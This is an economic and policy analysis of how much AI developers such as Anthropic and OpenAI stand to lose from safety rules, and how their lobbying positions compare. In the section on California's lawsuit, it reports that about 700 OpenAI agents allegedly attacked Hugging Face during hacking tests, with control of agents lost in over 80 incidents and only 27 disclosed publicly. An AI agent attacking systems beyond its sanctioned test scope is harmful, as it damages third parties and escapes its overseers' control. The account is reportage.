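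OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion by AIStockWire's count, and most of their cancellation terms are not public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised the computing budget it showed investors by more than 40% between February and July. Anthropic has begun to equip data centres for its own use, with $125.2 billion in lease payments over five years. Commitments like these give a developer more to lose from a later limit on training.

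### Staff, data and customers

Developers compete fiercely for researchers. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company, mainly to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer and some of his colleagues. In 2025 it reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hire its leaders. Their skills were useful to another employer, but companies don't own their staff. If a rule stopped one developer's research, its best people could join a competitor, and the developer would get nothing for losing them. If a rule stopped such research everywhere, they could still earn a good living in other software or in finance, though probably less than now. Many also hold shares in their employer, which would lose value at the same time as their skills.

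Some know-how is harder to put to other uses. For example, a developer's records of which training methods failed are valuable to anyone planning a similar training run but to very few other people.

Data is probably a small part of a developer's value. Much of the text that developers train on comes from the public internet, where competitors can also find it. Licences for private data cost little compared with computing power. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or a thousandth of OpenAI's current annual revenue. Records of how customers use a model may be worth more, but privacy promises limit a developer's ability to use or sell them.

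Customers are a larger but less secure asset. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year at the time of its filing, up from 950 in September 2025. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, a fortieth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers under non-cancelable contracts. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users, and ChatGPT is probably the best-known brand in the industry.

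A developer that could not offer a new model might still sell its customers other software, or a competitor's model for a commission. It would earn less, because the customers came for its own models. A rule that restricted only one developer would send many of its customers to competitors within weeks. The developer might keep most of them if the rule restricted all developers, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

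### Profits from models that do not exist yet

Cash and the current business account for only a small part of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. Tully reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. The sale and a private placement raised another $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together, these sums equal about 16% of the valuation.

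In the third quarter, Anthropic's profit was about 11% of its revenue, before costs such as paying staff in shares. At that rate it would earn $7.4 billion a year. If the profit never grew and investors discounted it at 10%, the business would be worth $74 billion, or 5% of the valuation. Nearly 80% of the valuation therefore depends on growth.

Anthropic's profit would be much higher if it stopped developing new models, because by Kahn's figures research uses several times as much computing power as serving customers. But without new models, the customers would eventually leave. If Anthropic kept half its present revenue as profit for three years and then earned nothing, those profits would be worth about $84 billion today, still less than 6% of the valuation. Some of the expected growth could come from selling existing models to more people, but that growth would not last long if competitors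 kept improving their models.

The company's filing supports this reading. According to Mowshowitz, its central business plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and it expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover its spending on computing power. OpenAI's position is similar. Its valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annual revenue of about $50 billion, and Stan reports that it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in.

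In the earlier example of an oil company with level profits, 29% of the value depended on oil that it had not yet added to its proved reserves. An AI developer resembles an oil company that has a few months of oil left and shareholders who are confident that it will find much larger fields. If the developer is barred from training a more capable model, it cannot recover the profit it expected from that model in another industry, so the specificity of that expected profit is close to 1.

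### The fall in AI shares

In the autumn of 2026 investors sharply cut their valuations of AI companies, although the companies' assets had changed very little. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had circulated among investors. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the two figures defined revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI does not, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI had not lost any customers, but that day shares in CoreWeave fell 8%, those in Oracle 6% and those in Nvidia 3%.

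In late October investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Three weeks later it priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). The difference of $300 billion to $500 billion is larger than all the cash it had after the sale. Even so, the price was above the range Anthropic had given investors beforehand (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its autumn fundraising but settled for $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

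Anthropic's shares then fell more than 11% on 20 November, their second day of trading, while the Nasdaq index fell more than 3% (news report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026)). On 4 December the shares rose 11% to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026)). Each of these share price moves changed Anthropic's market value by well over $100 billion.

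Such large movements make it hard to measure exposure with an event study like Meng's. If a rule would cost Anthropic 10% of its value and news makes the rule ten percentage points more likely, the shares should fall by 1%. Nobody could reliably detect a 1% fall in a share price that sometimes moves by 11% in a day. The amount at stake also changed in the autumn, since a company whose shareholders expect less from future models has less to lose from a limit on them.

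### Single-business and diversified developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are single-business firms. Their main competitors mostly belong to companies that earned large profits before they sold any AI models. The table's figures for those companies come from their annual reports.

| Company | Annual revenue | Main source of revenue | Capital spending or commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67 billion (third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate) | AI models | $441.7 billion in non-cancelable contracts |
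| OpenAI | About $50 billion (September 2026, at an annual rate) | AI models | $730.4 billion in signed contracts |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion (2025) | Advertising, nearly three quarters | About $91 billion in 2025 |
| Microsoft | About $282 billion (year to June 2025) | Business software and cloud computing | About $88 billion in the year to June 2025 |
| Meta | About $200 billion (2025) | Advertising, nearly all | About $72 billion in 2025 |
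| Amazon | About $717 billion (2025) | Retail and cloud computing | About $130 billion in 2025 |

Anthropic's revenue looks larger than OpenAI's partly because the two count sales through cloud companies differently. The other four companies do not report how much they earn from frontier models, and the number would be hard to define. For example, Google uses its Gemini models in its search engine, and nobody can say exactly how much advertising revenue it would lose without them.

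These companies can also find other uses for their chips more easily. Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and it would still need many of them if it stopped training frontier models. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns AI chips and data centres worth $200 billion, and an industry-wide rule removes 60% of their value. The company would lose 4% of its value, about twice the share that DuPont might have lost on its CFC plants. It would also lose any value shareholders had placed on its future models, but that is probably a much smaller share of its total value than at Anthropic.

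Alphabet might even recover some of the loss. Chatbots compete with its search engine, so a limit on more capable models could protect its advertising revenue. Alphabet could not count on this gain, because existing chatbots are good enough to take some searches away from Google.

SpaceX falls between the two groups. When it bought xAI in February 2026, the deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of the company, including its rocket and satellite businesses, at $1 trillion, so AI made up a fifth of the combined value. But the original Anthropic contract alone is worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX, about as much as Musk had predicted the whole company would earn in revenue in 2025. A rule that reduced Anthropic's need for computing power could therefore hurt SpaceX even if it didn't affect Grok.

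The other diversified companies have similar ties to the single-business developers. According to AIStockWire, Microsoft has about $300 billion in signed computing contracts, most of it from OpenAI, and Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together. If a rule left either developer unable to pay, the supplier would have to find other customers for the chips, probably when chip rental prices were falling. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. New investment has since diluted that share, but a 20% stake would still be worth $250 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. Oracle does not train frontier models, but it has about $300 billion in contracts with OpenAI, so it may have more to lose from a limit on training, relative to its size, than some companies that do train them.

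## How much value would AI safety rules take from developers?

The AI safety laws in force in the United States and the European Union mostly require documents, and none of them limits training. Publishing a safety plan would probably cost Anthropic less than a thousandth of its annual revenue. Most of the company's value depends on models it has not yet trained, so a permanent halt on training would eliminate that value. Between those extremes, a rule's cost depends mainly on how long it can keep a finished model off the market.

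The percentages in the table are rough illustrations for Anthropic, using its November valuation of $1.5 trillion and a discount rate of 10%.

| Rule | Assets that lose value, and how | Firms that might gain | Possible loss of Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Know-how, if the documents help rivals | Careful developers, if customers read the reports | Under 0.01% |
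| Outside testing | Model weights, if testing delays a release | Testing firms | Under 0.1%, plus the cost of any delay |
| Licensing, or power to block a release | Model weights, which age while they wait | Rivals whose models are already on sale | 0.8% if every release comes a month late |
| Liability for harm | Anything the firm could use to pay a judgment | Insurers and developers of safer models | 0.7% for a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion judgment |
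| Limits on training | Expected profits from future models, and computing contracts | Developers outside the rule, and perhaps owners of the best existing models | About 4% for a six-month pause, 60% to 85% for a permanent halt |

### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers may leave out trade secrets, so publishing these documents should barely reduce the value of their know-how.

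The governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also dropped a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have cost developers much more than the fines. The amended text, which the New York State Senate printed in January 2026, requires large developers to register with the state and share the cost of its oversight, but it does not let officials refuse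 a registration because a model is unsafe. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

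| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Similar, plus registration and a share of oversight costs; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | In force from January 2027 |
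| EU AI Act | All developers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties generally apply above 10²⁵ operations | Document models; for the most powerful, also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Publish a framework and model reports; yearly audit for large developers; continuing outside verification for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Referred to House committees in July 2026 |

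The state penalties are tiny compared with developers' revenue. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish. If a court agreed and imposed the maximum penalty for one violation, OpenAI would owe $1 million, about ten minutes of its revenue.

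European fines could be much larger, and they fall heavily on diversified firms. A fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic but $12 billion for Alphabet, because it counts Alphabet's advertising revenue. The federal bill's daily penalties would weigh most on smaller developers. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue but 22% of average annual revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large.

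Few estimates of compliance costs exist. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate how long a company would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly the work of one full-time employee. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, which is less than a thousandth of 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2024 that some models then in training cost $1 billion, and $562,000 is about 0.06% of that.

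These estimates are guesses by language models, not records of actual spending, and they leave out most of the cost of running safety tests. But even a cost of $10 million a year would be only 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue. SB 53 also adds less than the total cost of compliance, because the main developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before the law. Better-known European estimates, such as those prepared for the European Commission in 2021, mostly concern "high-risk" products such as hiring software and do not apply to these duties.

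### Outside testing

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to their internal records at any time, to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much more demanding than the audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

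Nobody has a good estimate of what verification would cost, since the licensed organisations do not exist yet. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, gives a rough idea. Its budget in 2025 was about £66 million ($88 million). If Anthropic alone paid for an organisation of that size, it would spend 0.13% of its revenue. Delay could cost more, if the verifier took a long time or the developer had to fix a problem before release.

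### What does a month's delay cost?

Suppose a model would earn $5 billion a month for twelve months, until the developer replaces it on a fixed date. If a review delays the launch by a month, the model earns for only eleven months and brings in $5 billion less, a loss of about 8%. Some customers would use the developer's previous model while they waited, which would offset part of that loss. If the previous model brought in $3 billion that month, the net loss would be $2 billion. If rivals had to wait as well, fewer customers would leave, and the previous model might bring in $4 billion, reducing the net loss to $1 billion.

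A rule that delays every release by a month also delays each model's replacement, so each model still earns for twelve months but starts a month later. At a discount rate of 10%, receiving all future profits a month later lowers their present value by 0.8%, or $12 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

A model's useful life may be shorter than twelve months. OpenAI's Sol was the company's best general-purpose model for five months at most, and a month's delay would take at least a fifth of the revenue from a model with so short a life. New models may also earn the most at the start. If profit halves every three months, a model earns 21% of its lifetime profit in the first month, and a developer would lose roughly that share by waiting a month while its rivals did not.

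The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require developers to get permission before each release. A suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, and the Secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. If a model earns steadily for a year, a 45-day suspension would remove 12% of its revenue, and the two periods together would remove 37%. The loss could be greater if the order covered only one developer, since many business customers can leave with little or no notice and might not come back.

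A developer could in theory ignore the order and pay the fine. The model in the example earns $164 million a day, so a fine of $10 million a day would take only 6% of its revenue. The criminal penalties are therefore a more serious deterrent. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, reports that wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

The European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. But a developer that left the European market would lose only its European sales. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combines a power to block models with a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws.

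### California's suit against OpenAI

Unlike the cost of the other rules, the cost of liability depends on whether something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform for two and a half days in July, during tests of their hacking ability. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27.

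SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. California Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

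The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for more than 200,000 violations in its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. A penalty of that size would be about 0.6% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

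Bonta also asked the court to make OpenAI repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI may have little profit to surrender, since it expects to spend far more than it takes in and the attack happened during testing rather than through a product it sold. Repayments to customers could be larger if the court finds that misleading safety claims persuaded people to subscribe.

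The most expensive outcome for OpenAI is probably a court order about how it tests its models. Better isolation and monitoring might cost little, and OpenAI has said it is already improving both. But an order that stopped some testing for three months could delay its next model while competitors carried on. If the model's profit would have halved every three months, OpenAI could lose about half of it. Such an order would affect OpenAI much as a licensing rule would, and its competitors would gain customers.

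The suit also shows that a developer can face liability without any AI safety law. The FRONTIER Act would override the state safety laws but preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so it would probably not prevent similar suits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. In the European Union, new product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 cover software and do not require injured people to prove that the maker was careless.

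A firm cannot pay out more than it has, so richer companies can lose more from liability. Suppose a diversified firm worth $3 trillion and a start-up worth $10 billion each have a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The diversified firm's expected loss is $5 billion, while the start-up's is only $100 million because it can pay at most $10 billion. The start-up still has more at stake as a share of its value, 1% compared with 0.17%. But it would pay for only a fiftieth of the harm, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention.

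### A halt on training

A permanent halt would eliminate Anthropic's profit from future models and, with it, 78% of the company's value. Anthropic would keep roughly $242 billion in cash and three more years of profit from its current models, worth about $84 billion. The loss would be nearly a hundred times the cost of releasing every model a month late, which would only postpone the profit from future models.

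Contracts for computing power would add to the loss. Anthropic's non-cancelable contracts have a present value of about $271 billion. If three quarters of that amount pays for research, and the company could sublet that computing power for half of what it pays, it would lose another $102 billion, bringing its total loss to 85% of its value.

If the halt applied to every developer worldwide, no rival could release a better model, so Anthropic might keep its customers for much longer. If it earned annual profits equal to half its present revenue forever, its existing models would be worth $335 billion, and it would lose 62% of its value, not counting the cost of the unused computing power. But competition could push prices down once several companies were selling models that none of them could improve.

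A temporary pause would cost far less. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked developers to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. A six-month delay in profits from its future models would cost Anthropic about 3.6% of its value, plus perhaps half a percentage point for idle computing power. This assumes that everyone pauses. If Chinese developers did not, American companies could lose their lead and many of their customers.

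### Share prices

No published event study seems to have isolated the effect of an AI safety law on a frontier developer's value. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most at stake, were not publicly traded when governments passed most of these laws. Alphabet and Microsoft were, but a light rule would affect such a small share of their value that investors' reaction would be hard to detect.

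The closest studies concern other kinds of rules. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues examined Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about a month in spring 2023. Shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones. Those companies used AI rather than developing it. The gap also seems large for a temporary ban on one product, so investors may have feared wider restrictions. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value on average when the US government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. This suggests investors react when a rule removes sales, which publishing a safety plan does not.

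Researchers could try the method Meng applied to the Waxman–Markey bill on SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. Online bettors had traded on whether he would sign it. But he announced the veto on a Sunday, so Monday's share prices also reflected other weekend news.

### Do light rules lead to heavier ones?

A developer might oppose a cheap rule because it expects a costlier one to follow. Suppose a transparency law would cost Anthropic 0.01% of its value but would also make a permanent halt one percentage point more likely. If a halt would remove 78% of the company's value, the added risk has an expected cost of 0.78%, 78 times the direct cost of the law.

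New York gives this argument some support. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, but *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a proposal for a stronger version that would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The first law also created an office that can add reporting duties by regulation, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices could also matter outside the state.

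But the attack on Hugging Face came between the first New York law and these proposals, and may explain them better. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York had also weakened its law in March, so new rules do not always become stricter. The Montreal Protocol is a clearer example of rules tightening, although new evidence of ozone damage and progress on substitutes helped cause this.

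Lawmakers can also make a rule harder to tighten. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller developers. It would also prevent states from adding their own duties on the subjects it covers. A developer that fears a series of stricter state laws might reasonably prefer this federal law, even though it contains an emergency power that SB 53 lacks.

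Published safety plans can also create legal risk. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, so each promise a developer adds is another it could be penalised for breaking. In the California suit, Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. This legal risk gives developers a reason to write vague plans, and perhaps to oppose laws that require detailed ones.

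### Could a rule make a developer more valuable?

Safety rules might increase sales by making customers trust AI more. SB 53's preamble predicts that transparency will improve public trust, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, also links regulation to trust. Anthropic's profit is about 11% of its revenue, so a sales increase of only 1.2% would pay for $88 million of outside testing a year. Nobody has shown that regulation has increased AI sales. A developer can also hire outside testers without a law, though customers may find it easier to trust tests that every developer has to pass.

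Rules with high fixed costs could also favour large AI developers by keeping competitors out, as the CFC phase-out favoured DuPont over small producers. A $10 million compliance bill is 2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 0.015% for Anthropic.

The current laws would do little to protect large developers, however, because their thresholds exempt most small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a newcomer would not need a verification organisation until it had both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, while its larger rivals would need one from the start. Computing power is a much bigger obstacle for a new developer than any of these duties. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training could deter newcomers more, especially if officials took months to decide and investors would not pay for chips until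 the licence was granted.

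## Do AI developers' positions on regulation match their exposure?

Exposure poorly predicts which AI developers oppose safety rules, though it better predicts which rules they oppose. Anthropic and OpenAI have more to lose from these rules, relative to their value, than Google, Meta or Microsoft, so on exposure alone they should be the most hostile. But Anthropic has backed more of the rules than any other large developer, while Google and Meta have opposed several that would barely affect them. OpenAI's assets are very similar to Anthropic's, yet it fought a strict California bill in 2024 and now asks Congress for mandatory rules.

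### Six developers and four sets of rules

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was stricter than the state laws that followed. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and pay for outside audits. The attorney general could have sued them for serious harm. Most of the table's entries on state bills come from *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. A dash means the company has no known public position.

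| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support, after amendments | Support | Welcomed it once signed | Circulated its own draft; wants mandatory testing and audits |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for exemptions in 2025; claimed in 2026 to have supported it | Claimed in 2026 to have supported it | Wants mandatory national rules |
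| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Preferred federal to state rules in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | – | Trade groups opposed | Wanted federal law to override state laws in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Opposed | – | – | Proposed licensing powerful models in 2023 |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | – | – | – |

Google and Meta mostly left it to trade groups to take positions on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 names Anthropic as a supporter and mentions no other developer. It lists three business associations, including TechNet, as opposed unless the bill was amended. Google belongs to TechNet, but a member may disagree with its association, as PG&E did with the Chamber of Commerce over climate policy.

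OpenAI's position on SB 53 is the hardest to classify. In an August 2025 letter to the governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its head of global affairs asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already promised to sign the code and was working with a federal agency on testing, so the change would have removed most of what the state law added. A year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. He also wrote that OpenAI now backed some other California bills it had earlier declined to endorse, because AI had become so much more capable.

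No developer has clearly endorsed the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill from researchers, think tanks and advocacy groups, but none from an AI company. OpenAI came fairly close to an endorsement in July, when Lehane (2026) called the sponsors' work "a productive step forward" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

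### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Google and Microsoft each spent more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Relative to revenue, though, OpenAI spent nearly twice as much as Meta. That gap is probably larger for lobbying on AI alone, because Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, competition law and many other issues.

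Election spending shows a donor's position more clearly. Leading the Future, a political committee founded in August 2025, supports candidates who want light regulation and a single national law on AI. It reported raising $125 million that year. Its largest backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave jointly with his wife. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, but the donation still makes OpenAI's later claim to have supported the RAISE Act less convincing.

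In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees, and early in 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million on state elections.

These sums are large compared with the cost of complying with the present laws. Even if compliance cost a developer $10 million a year, $125 million would cover more than twelve years of it. Donors would be unlikely to spend this much over safety plans and incident reports alone, so they presumably expect more expensive rules later or want influence over other AI issues, such as data centres and copyright.

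### The cost of the rule

When the California legislature debated SB 1047, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all single-business firms. Two of the three supported the bill, and all three diversified firms opposed it. That is the reverse of what exposure predicts, but it could easily be chance. If two supporters were picked at random from the six firms, both would be single-business firms one time in five.

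Comparing one developer's positions on different rules is more informative. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, asked for exemptions from the milder SB 53, and later claimed to have supported SB 53. It has also tried to limit the kinds of liability that could cost it most. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies which volunteered for federal testing be protected from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. A year later it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, provided that the developer had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept an inexpensive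 publication requirement in return for protection from judgments that could reach billions of dollars.

In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every large company disliked SB 1047 far more than it disliked ordinary legislation, and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large. Amodei spent weeks drafting alternatives and talking to other developers, and thinks Anthropic nearly persuaded them to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. His post appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

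Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as supportive of regulation. His description of the other companies is still believable, because they openly opposed SB 1047 in letters, while several of them said little about SB 53.

OpenAI's position has also changed in ways that its assets cannot explain. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The company was by then worth several times what it had been in 2024, so it had more to lose from strict rules than it did in 2023.

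One explanation is that rules became harder to avoid. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986, when it supported an international treaty partly because it feared a stricter American rule. OpenAI prefers a single national standard. In a July article, Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to the federal government. But OpenAI may also have meant what it said about capabilities. The danger and the chance of regulation increased in the same months, so we can't use the timing to distinguish between the two explanations.

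### Developers' influence over the text

A developer may support a law because it has already persuaded legislators to remove the expensive parts. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of including those assessments in their public reports. Amodei writes that SB 53 drew partly on a stronger draft Anthropic had prepared, but that the bill's author had to compromise to keep another large AI company at least neutral.

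If that is right, the developers that never endorsed SB 53 may have affected its content more than the one that did. Once a legislator knows that opposition from every large company will probably bring a veto, a company can win changes in return for staying silent. The positions in the table are therefore partly responses to bills the companies had already shaped.

Something similar may have happened in Europe. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had attended special workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice, while other participants had much less access. Good access did not guarantee support for the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft then signed it, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

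### Why diversified firms objected

A company can have good reason to write a letter opposing a law even when its exposure is small. If a law would cost a company worth $1.5 trillion $100 million over ten years, the company would lose less than 0.01% of its value. But if spending $200,000 of staff time on a letter and a few meetings makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass, the company saves an expected $1 million, five times what it spent. It also already has lobbyists on its payroll who can do the work.

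Google mainly objected to the number of rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) reports that the company warned that SB 1047's testing requirements and state oversight could fragment regulation, and asked California to align with federal efforts instead. A company that sells in every state could face dozens of different reporting systems, even if each is cheap to comply with. TechNet's other argument against SB 53, that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, is less persuasive because the law lets developers omit trade secrets.

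Large companies may also oppose a mild law to prevent a stricter one, and Amodei's account gives them some reason to. He writes that Anthropic described SB 53 as only a beginning, and that the law's passage helped the company promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also says Anthropic played a key part in the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

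Meta had a further objection because it released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of other people have saved and altered. To allow for this, SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but Meta still risked lawsuits over what others did with its models. In Brussels, it had asked for exemptions for open models, according to the Future of Life Institute.

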